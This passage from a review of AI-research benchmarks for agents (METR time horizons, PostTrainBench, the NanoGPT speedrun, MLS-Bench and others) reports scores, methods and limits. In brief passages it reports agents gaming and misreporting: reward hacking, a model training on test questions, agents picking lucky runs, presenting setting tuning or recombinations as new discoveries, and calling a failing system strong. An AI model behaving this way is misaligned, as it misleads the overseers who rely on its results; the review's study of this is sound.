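Every result is then reduced to a pass or a fail. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours, and every problem counts as an eight-hour task. This discards much of what RE-Bench measures, because an agent that narrowly beats the human average gets the same pass as one that doubles it.

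Finally, they fit a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. h and β are the values that best fit the agent's passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

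For o3, Kwa and colleagues found a 50 per cent time horizon of about 110 minutes. They also found that 80 per cent horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. With a ratio of five, β is about 0.86 (using natural logarithms), and an agent with o3's horizon would have these chances:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
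| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

The 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. For example, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

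Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the precise rate depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on a revised suite of 228 tasks, compared with 165 days on the old suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the change of suite. METR has since corrected a curve-fitting mistake that affected these figures.

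### Why the suite can no longer measure the strongest models

To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and it is running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five of those 31 have measured human times. The rest rely on estimates.

A rough calculation suggests that the 31 long tasks do little to distinguish between agents with long horizons. If each task took exactly eight hours and β was 0.86, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would pass about 21 of them, and one with a 60-hour horizon about 26. A threefold difference in estimated horizon would therefore depend on five tasks, and a few faulty scorers or bad time estimates could produce it by accident. The uncertainty was large even before models reached this range. METR estimated a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a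 confidence interval from just under three hours to just over 12.

In spring 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong post *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* predicted that if models' time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, they would reach 16 hours within a year and METR could no longer measure them with HCAST. The prediction was nearly right to the month. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

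Longer tasks would help, but a single human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a week of an expert's time, and METR needs successful attempts. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study succeeded. Cheating is another difficulty. METR looks for reward hacking before it fits the curve, but researchers still dispute the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How these tasks differ from real projects

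Wijk and colleagues warn that RE-Bench probably makes agents look better than they would on real research. Its problems are small and have clear goals, and participants usually find out quickly whether a change helped. A real project can last for months, involve a large codebase and compete with other projects for the same processors. Agents gained their early lead through fast trial and error, which works best when each trial takes little time and computing power and a score is readily available.

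The wider task suite has the same bias. Kwa and colleagues note that real work is rarely scored automatically and often involves other people, limited resources and changing conditions. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, even after allowing for task length. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

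It is less clear whether messiness slows agents' progress or only lowers their starting point. The commenter who predicted the 16-hour limit guessed that horizons on well-defined tasks would double every three to four months, because companies can train models directly on anything a program can score. On more realistic tasks, the commenter expected horizons to keep doubling every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on their more and less messy tasks. This is only weak evidence against the guess, because even the messier tasks had automatic scorers.

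The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. METR's professionals are skilled, but they know about as much about a task's background as a new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On those ratios, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes.

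## How well do agents improve the training of language models?

RE-Bench gives agents small AI engineering tasks. In other tests, the whole task is to train a language model. The agent changes how the model learns, and the researchers then measure how well the model performs or how quickly it reached that level.

### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, has 28 tasks. In each, an agent prepares one of four base models for one of seven tests, for example Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The other models are SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The agent has up to ten hours on one H100 for each task. Running all 28 tasks costs up to about $840 in GPU time, plus from under $35 to about $910 for model usage, depending on the agent.

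The comparison is with the developers' official versions of the same models. To combine the seven tests into one number, Rank and colleagues give test i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (officialᵢ − rawᵢ)

where officialᵢ and rawᵢ are the average scores of the official and raw models on that test. They then rescale the weights to add up to one. A test on which official training gained few points therefore counts for more. This is equivalent to averaging normalised scores, with the raw models at 0 and the official ones at 1, and then stretching the scale to run from 7.5 to 51.1.

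The best agent in the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. That is about 36 per cent of the way from the raw models' score of 7.5 to the official models' score of 51.1.

| Test | Subject | Raw model | Raw model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
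| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent's result looks less impressive next to the fourth column, where the raw model scores 18.1 with a few solved examples in its prompt and no training. The agent's lead over that score comes entirely from function calling, which means writing a correct command for another program. On the other six tests, the models trained by Opus 4.6 have a slightly lower weighted average than the raw models with examples.

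Raw models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, they score 8.5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30 per cent overall fairly easily, by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. Getting close to 50 per cent probably requires harder methods, such as training on the output of a stronger model.

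Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The agents put most of their effort into preparing data and adjusting settings. Many also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

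Scores rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9, and Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 17.1. The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4, while the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2.5 points.

Models trained by agents beat the official versions in three of the cases that Rank and colleagues highlight. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91 per cent on the same test, compared with 84 per cent for the official version. The third win, 33 per cent against 31 for Gemma on GPQA, is too small to mean much. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, and the 33 per cent is a high result picked from many runs.

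The function-calling wins are much larger, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained its model on that test's questions in some runs, so the result depends on the judge having caught every case. Google's version also had to serve many other purposes, though a developer who wanted a small model for one narrow job might still find the agent's version more useful.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in pretraining, the stage before post-training and the more expensive of the two, in which a model learns to predict text. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on text outside the training data falls to 3.28. The shortest training time wins. Because the target loss is fixed, a contestant cannot win by training a worse model.

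Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. With help from Claude Code, METR (2026) classified each record by the origin and depth of its idea. Ideas taken straight from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing ideas contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to about 31. Ideas of shallow or moderate depth account for about 21 of the 31. One record made training 30 per cent faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

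The inventions were still useful outside the contest. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of text). Muon was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, called Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but notes that they look much like a random sample of recent human ones. Nobody has disclosed how much the agents' runs cost, how many failed, or how closely people directed them, so the records alone show little about what an agent can do by itself.

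### From hints to records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of agents on the speedrun. It turned past records into tasks in which agents tried to reproduce the human improvements, with hints such as an outline of the new code. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If a record cut training from ten minutes to eight and the agent's version took nine, the agent would score 50 per cent. The models were from the generation of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46 per cent.

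A year later, agents beat the human record on another track of the contest, where the winner is whoever needs the fewest training steps. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each change to the weights is. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 search for improvements for two weeks. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

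The best agent therefore needed 2 per cent fewer steps than the best human entry, which it could build on. The agents could read people's submissions to the contest, and both of their final programs use Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only because the staff restarted the agent, which then checked for new submissions. The staff intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it had spent too long on. Claude also kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions not to, and sat idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

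In one phase, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a check for novelty. The agents produced many proposals, but none improved on the baseline. They were good at combining known methods and tuning them, which is most of what the contest rewards.

The two tests differ too much for their results to form a trend. Zhao and colleagues asked older models to re-create a particular improvement, while Prime Intellect accepted any improvement and paid for thousands of attempts to find one.

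### The search without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that relying on other people's submissions made the agents less likely to develop their own ideas. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a repeat of the test in August 2026, without internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, using eight H200s for each run. The agents received a training program that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed. The lowest step count claimed by a human at that point was 2,600.

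Training is partly random, so an agent could easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement. To claim a record, it had to train the model eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Most models attempted the whole task at least three times, and the company continued the most promising attempt after about 24 hours. The table shows five of the results.

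| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap to human claim closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's scaffold | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point could easily be chance. Its final lead is much larger, but Fable 5 also ran for three times as long. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too large to explain this way.

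GPT-5.5's results give a rough idea of how much the human submissions helped. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read them, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. The August run was also much shorter and had less help from staff, so internet access probably explains only part of the difference. Fable 5 did better without the internet than either agent had with it. It may have learned about some of the relevant methods in training, since the models' training data end at different dates.

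According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models had similar ideas, and the stronger ones ran better experiments. They tested borderline results several times, retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful method because of bugs in its own code.

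The agents handled noise particularly well. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of how much the loss varied between training runs, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself. In 42 of those, it also found that repeating a training run with the same random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) still gave a slightly different loss. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could detect smaller improvements by comparing two programs on the same seed.

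Even so, no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says it cannot tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the set-up. Much of the human speed-up came from applying existing ideas, so the lack of new methods may matter less than it seems. But METR found that inventions became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records to about a third of the later ones. As contestants use up the known ideas, an agent that can only recombine them should find it harder to keep up.

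### How much the gains cost

Agents that beat a record aren't necessarily a good way to improve training, because a person with the same budget might do better. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing the two by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the expert on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

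METR first estimated the cost of human progress on the speedrun. Answers from two prolific contestants imply that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. A language model's estimates from the contest's records gave a similar figure. METR rounded the cost to $2,500 and stresses that it could be far off in either direction.

It then started six agents from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds of training time and let each spend up to $10,000. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2 per cent, or one second of training time.

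GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The models had selected lucky runs, much as agents do on Kaggle problems when they rely on a noisy validation score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainers would accept only about 70 per cent of the models' changes.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to four machines with H100s and used them wastefully. A more economical set-up would cost less, but METR doubts that it would raise the best speed-up the agents reached. METR thinks that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that once an agent has found those, spending more on it or starting a second copy achieves little. A person working with an agent might do better than either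 alone, but METR did not test this.

Agents made similarly modest gains on the speedrun in a benchmark by the company Intology. According to Prime Intellect, agents given 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access recovered less than 10 per cent of the progress humans had made in five months. METR's and Intology's results are compatible with Fable 5's 82 per cent, because the tests used different models and tracks, and Prime Intellect started its agents from a program with far more room for improvement than METR's record.

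### Anthropic's own experiments

The starting point matters just as much in a test where Anthropic has its own models speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reports that its models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Since speed-ups multiply, a 52-fold speed-up is equivalent to nearly three successive 4-fold speed-ups (4 × 4 × 4 is 64). The human figure covers only the first 4-fold speed-up, so it doesn't establish that the agent did about two working days' worth of human labour. Later improvements could take a person much longer, or a good engineer might find several at once.

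A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code is very slow. METR's agents started with code that dozens of people had spent almost two years making faster, and they gained about 1 per cent, so similar models could produce both results. An agent that can quickly fix inefficient code would save an AI company a lot of routine work, but the company's most important training code is probably closer to the speedrun record, because its engineers have already spent years on it.

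Anthropic has also published two experiments that compare agents with human researchers on AI safety problems. The August 2026 experiment involved what Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, and the April one involved the automated weak-to-strong researcher. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, with the aim that the strong model ends up better than the weaker one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

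Kirgis and colleagues describe the April experiment as a long task with an automatic score. Several agents worked in parallel on the training method, and the score measured how well the strong model performed afterwards. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than the people in a limited comparison. The task is more relevant to AI safety than speeding up a training script, but the agents still had a score to improve. A method that does well on one set of questions may fail on other data or with a larger model, so the result needs testing in settings the agents did not use to develop it.

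In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller commercial model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card. Saving weeks on a commercial model would be stronger evidence of useful work than any score on PostTrainBench, but outsiders would need to know how much of the work the agent did.

### When a gain carries over

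An AI company cares about faster training of a small model only if the same change helps with a large one. Muon is encouraging because it began in the speedrun and spread to much larger models. But METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably has little in common with training one with more than 100 billion. Prime Intellect also does not claim that its agents' methods would be useful in real model training.

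The cost of checking results also limits where this kind of search can work. A speedrun entry trains in less than two minutes, but METR points out that a change to the pretraining of a leading model may show its value only after millions of dollars of computing. METR expects some other work at AI companies to be cheap to verify, such as improving post-training and making finished models run faster. Agents that search well could be useful there soon, if people have already chosen a measure worth improving.

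## Can a benchmark test whether agents invent better methods?

On the speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents mostly combined and tuned known methods, but the speedrun is one narrow contest. In at least six benchmarks, agents try to find better methods for a wider range of machine-learning problems. All six use a metric to score the results, so nobody has to judge whether an idea is good.

MLGym is the closest of the six to the Kaggle-style tests. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) lists MLGym's 13 tasks, which include predicting house prices, classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, getting a simulated car up a hill and playing the prisoner's dilemma. An agent passes a task if it beats the baseline, an existing method supplied for comparison. A second score reflects the quality of the agent's successive submissions. In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) object that problems like CIFAR-10 do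 not represent current research. They took the tasks for their own benchmark from competitions at research conferences.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) challenges agents to match the best published results on 20 tasks. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi and colleagues) removes the new method from a recent paper's code and tests whether an agent can find one as good. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) and *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) give agents existing research code and ask them to improve a particular part of it.

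| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the agent may change | Budget for an attempt | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGym | 13 problems, from standard datasets to simple games | Its solution code | 30 minutes, or 1 to 12 hours | The supplied baseline |
| MLRC-Bench | 7 conference competitions | The folder with the method | Usually 5 hours and 50 actions | Baseline = 0, best human entry = 100 |
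| AIRS-Bench | 17 published papers | Everything, with no starting code | 24 hours on one H200 | Worst agent result = 0, best published result = 1 |
| ResearchGym | 5 conference papers from 2025 | Everything except the evaluation | 12 hours and $10 of model usage | Withheld method = 1 |
| FML-bench | 18 tasks from public research code | A fixed list of files | 100 experiments | Baseline = 0 |
| MLS-Bench | 140 research questions in 12 areas | One component | 20 actions, with at most 3 tests | Worst human method = 0, best = 50 |

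Two sources disagree about MLGym's time limit: Garikaparthi and colleagues give 30 minutes, while Lupidi and colleagues put it between one and 12 hours.

### The gap to the best human entry

The competitions in MLRC-Bench date from 2022 to 2024. In one, contestants make an image model forget part of its training data without damaging the rest of what it learned. In others, they merge several language models into one, predict rainfall from satellite data, or recover the hidden trigger that makes a tampered language model misbehave.

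The agent starts with a working baseline and cannot edit the evaluation program or see the test data. After the attempt, the researchers take the version of the code that did best on separate development data and run it on the test data. The score is how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry the agent closed, as a percentage.

Each agent made eight attempts at each competition, and only the best one counted. Even so, the leading agent, which used an early version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, closed just 9.3 per cent of the gap on average. Most of that came from rainfall, where it closed 43.1 per cent, compared with an average of 3.7 per cent on the other six competitions. GPT-4o did slightly better on rainfall, with 47.5 per cent. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online, which would mean that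 their best results came on the competition that required the least invention.

The average is also sensitive to a single very low score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −94.7 in the competition on forgetting training data, which lowered its average to −5.2. On the other six competitions it averaged 9.7, almost the same as Gemini's 9.9.

To find out whether the agents lacked only good ideas, the researchers gave GPT-4o ideas from research papers and top contestants' reports. Its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The ideas did help on a more lenient measure, the chance that at least one of several attempts closes 5 per cent of the gap, but the agent still couldn't turn them into a competitive method.

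The researchers also tested whether an LLM judge can identify the ideas that work. OpenAI's o1 described the idea behind each program and rated it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including innovativeness. The correlation between innovativeness and test performance was −0.06, so ideas rated as more innovative did not tend to perform better. The correlations were similarly weak whether or not the judge could see the code.

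This is a good reason to test ideas by experiment rather than rely on a judge's opinion, and to be cautious about benchmarks such as *MLR-Bench* (2025), by Chen, Xiong and colleagues, where LLM reviewers assess the research. o1 may still have been right about which ideas were new, since new ideas often fail. Nearly all the programs also fell far short of the best human entries, so there were few successes that the ratings could have predicted.

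### Beating the published record

An agent in AIRS-Bench receives a dataset and a metric, but not the best published score or the method behind it. The tasks include answering questions, predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. Because their metrics have different units and limits, Lupidi and colleagues first convert each score s according to its distance from the best possible score, s_opt:

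φ(s) = −log10|s − s_opt|

They then normalise the result:

normalised score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

"Worst" is the lowest score that any agent achieved on the task. Suppose the metric is accuracy, with an optimum of 1. The worst agent scored 0.5, the best published method scores 0.9, and the agent being evaluated scored 0.8. Their distances from the optimum are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so their values of φ are about 0.30, 1.00 and 0.70. The evaluated agent's normalised score is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57. On a linear scale it would be 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

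The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the remaining error. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth as much as going from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes sense if the last few points are the hardest to gain. One drawback is that an agent's score depends on how badly the worst agent did. If another agent had scored 0.2 on this task, the normalised score in the example would rise from 0.57 to 0.67, even though the agent's own work had not changed.

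The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, and the best averaged 0.40. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, all far behind current ones, so the average is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The more lasting result is that at least one run beat the published record on four tasks.

| Task | Published best | Best agent | Published method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
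| Logical relation between two sentences | 90.5% | 93.1% | One fine-tuned language model | Two fine-tuned models, with a third program to combine their outputs |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.85 | 0.89 | A fine-tuned model with a new training objective | A weighted average of three models |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.85 | 0.88 | A fine-tuned model from 2020 | A later model, fine-tuned in the usual way |
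| Ride-share forecasting (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | A general forecasting model, not trained on this dataset | A standard recurrent network trained on this dataset |

The agent's solution to the logical-relation task, which Lupidi and colleagues call original, trains several models and learns how to combine them. This technique is known as stacking, and Kaggle contestants have used it for years. The pronoun and ride-share results are even more conventional. On sentence similarity, the agent used averaging to beat a new training objective that the human researchers had invented.

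An agent could therefore beat these records without a new method. The comparison also favours the agents, because the researchers ran each of the 14 combinations at least ten times on every task. A narrow win by the best of 140 or more runs could partly be luck.

### When the new method is missing

A published record may be weak because few people have tried to beat it recently. Garikaparthi and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing papers that major conferences had selected for special presentation in 2025. They used a language model and a set of filters to narrow 1,387 candidates to 90, then chose five by hand. To check each task, they put the withheld method back and confirmed that it gave roughly the published result.

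An agent with GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. It beat the strongest earlier method in its folder in only one of the 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks, most of which involve testing the method on another dataset or in a different setting.

The winning run was on a task about explaining which parts of a time series a model's prediction depends on. On the first of the task's two metrics, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.463 for the withheld published method and 0.448 for the baseline. On the second, it scored 0.525, against 0.602 for the published method and 0.573 for the baseline. The main score averages the two metrics, so the run counts as better than the published method even though it did worse than the baseline on the second metric. The agent combined several techniques in a way that differed from the published method, and Garikaparthi and colleagues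 regard the result as new.

Judging by their logs, the other runs failed because agents tended to settle on the first approach that ran, then adjust it for hours without checking that it was sound. They also changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped, and they started expensive experiments before making sure that the code worked. They were bad at running experiments in parallel, and they lost important information as their records grew. One agent described its system as in a strong state when it was earning an average reward of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. After its training crashed, another agent blamed the stalled log on a delay in the output and kept checking it for eight hours.

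The agents' progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve.

The agent still failed to beat the baseline on these tasks when the researchers gave it a hint describing the main idea of the withheld method. On a reinforcement-learning task, it correctly described the artificial training data generator it needed to build, but the one it built never produced any data. The hint did help on materials science text, where the agent reached 83 per cent of the published score, up from 49 per cent in its best run without the hint. From these results, Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor execution limited the agents more than a lack of ideas did.

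The agents' own ideas were repetitive, though. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method added a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalised changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The agents gave these methods names such as CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, which made them sound more different than they were.

The researchers later tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, with a limit of 24 hours and $20. On continual learning, both agents reached about 98 per cent of the published score, slightly below the baseline in the folder, which reaches about 99 per cent.

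### Closing off the alternatives to invention

A higher score can come from a better method, but also from more tuning, a larger model or a changed test. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench to rule out as many of these other explanations as possible. In a task about optimizers, for example, the agent may change the learning-rate schedule, because that is part of the method. General training settings, such as the batch size, must stay within fixed limits. A program also counts the model's parameters and rejects any submission over the cap. When the researchers removed the cap on some vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, a few oversized models beat the best human methods.

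Restrictions like these could prevent invention if they were too tight, so the researchers made the editable part of each program just wide enough to allow every strong human method for the problem. They rewrote each method within these limits and accepted the task only if all of the rewritten methods reproduced their published performance.

Each task also has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The final score is the geometric mean across settings, so an agent can't make up for a failure in one setting with a large gain in another. If a method scores 60, 60 and 5, the ordinary average is about 42, but the geometric mean is about 26.

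The best human methods average 42.6 on this scale. They fall short of 50 because different methods often win in different settings. The agents receive the complete code of these human methods, but most still do worse:

| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
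| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Despite the overall averages, Opus 4.6 beat the human methods by 50.1 to 41.3 in optimisation and theory, and by 45.6 to 41.7 in robotics. The agents also had only three tests to refine an idea, far fewer than a researcher would expect.

More tests might not be enough, however. Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts on a few tasks. Its best scores on the easier tasks rose but soon levelled off, and on a harder deep-learning task it never reached the best human method. The researchers also ran an evolutionary search that could see only two of a task's three settings. Its scores held steady or rose on those two but fell on the hidden one, so the results would have looked like progress if the hidden setting had not been tested.

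The researchers also gave agents more control over their experiments. In five tasks on pretraining language models, agents could divide the computing power for two full-sized test runs among models of different sizes. This is closer to how researchers work, since they usually try an idea on a small model before training a large one. GPT-5.4 improved with this freedom, but the other four models did worse.

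The researchers compared invention with tuning directly by telling the agents in one prompt to invent a new method and in another to do the best possible engineering. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both prompts. The weaker models did better when told to tune, especially after several rounds.

This comparison is less informative than it looks, because an agent asked for a new method may tune settings anyway. Experts who read the submissions found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus mostly searched for better settings and presented the result as a discovery. More generally, agents recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and called the combination new. Few components were actually new, and the agents seldom explained why those should help.

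### Does a broader search help?

If these benchmarks rewarded invention, an agent that explored many directions should beat one that only made small improvements. Zou and colleagues tested this by running six search strategies three times on each of 18 tasks, using the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. The simplest strategy, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it raises the validation score. The most complex, The AI Scientist v2, explores a branching tree of alternatives and keeps a journal of what it has learned.

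The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the metric's full range. Raising accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent scores 0.05, and any result below the baseline scores 0. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.193 and Autoresearch 0.192, while the other four agents averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

Zou and colleagues suggest that small steps work well when many small changes help, and that broader search works better when few do. They built a seventh agent that begins like Autoresearch and searches more broadly when it stops improving, and it averaged 0.208. This only mildly supports their explanation, because they designed the agent after seeing the first results and tested it on the same tasks.

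Autoresearch keeps every small change that helps, which is very close to what people mean by tuning, and this was enough to roughly match the best of the original strategies. An average over these tasks therefore can't distinguish tuning from invention. Tasks where small changes rarely help are a better test, and Autoresearch ranked sixth of the seven agents on those.

The distance an agent moves from the original code is a poor measure of novelty, because an agent can rewrite a program completely and end up with a textbook method, while a new idea may need only one line. Distance also had only a weak correlation with the agent's final improvement (0.12), which could easily be chance with 12 measures tested. The number of distinct families of solutions the agent tried had almost no correlation with improvement (0.01).

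### What a better score establishes

When a submission does better on data the agent has not seen, by a margin too large to be luck, something in it worked. The metric doesn't measure whether that something was new, which depends on the research literature. The AIRS-Bench records show how large the gap between performance and novelty can be. MLS-Bench narrows this gap by including the strongest known methods that its designers could reproduce, so an agent can't win just by recalling one of them, though it can still win by combining two.

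A better score is also weak evidence that anyone understands why the method works. An agent that changes five things at once may improve the result with one of them and slightly harm it with the other four. Transfer to new settings is better evidence, because a lucky adjustment to one dataset is unlikely to help on three, but it still doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

A company can use a faster training method without understanding it, but this becomes a problem when it wants to train a much larger model. Lyu and colleagues check that their small-scale tests rank the known methods in the same order as published results. This check is sensible, but a new method may scale differently from the known ones. Without an explanation of why the method works, the company can only find out by paying for the larger run.

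Scores can also miss invention. A promising new method often starts out worse than an old one that people have spent years tuning, and an agent that gets three tests has little chance of tuning the new one enough to catch up. A low score might mean a bad idea, a bug in the code or the wrong settings.

Benchmark designers could automate some of the missing checks. They could rerun each winning submission without the part the agent claims is new, and tune the baseline for as many steps as the agent used. If the tuned baseline did just as well, the new part was unnecessary. If it did worse, an expert would still have to read the code and decide whether the idea was new.

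## Can agents reproduce and replicate published papers?

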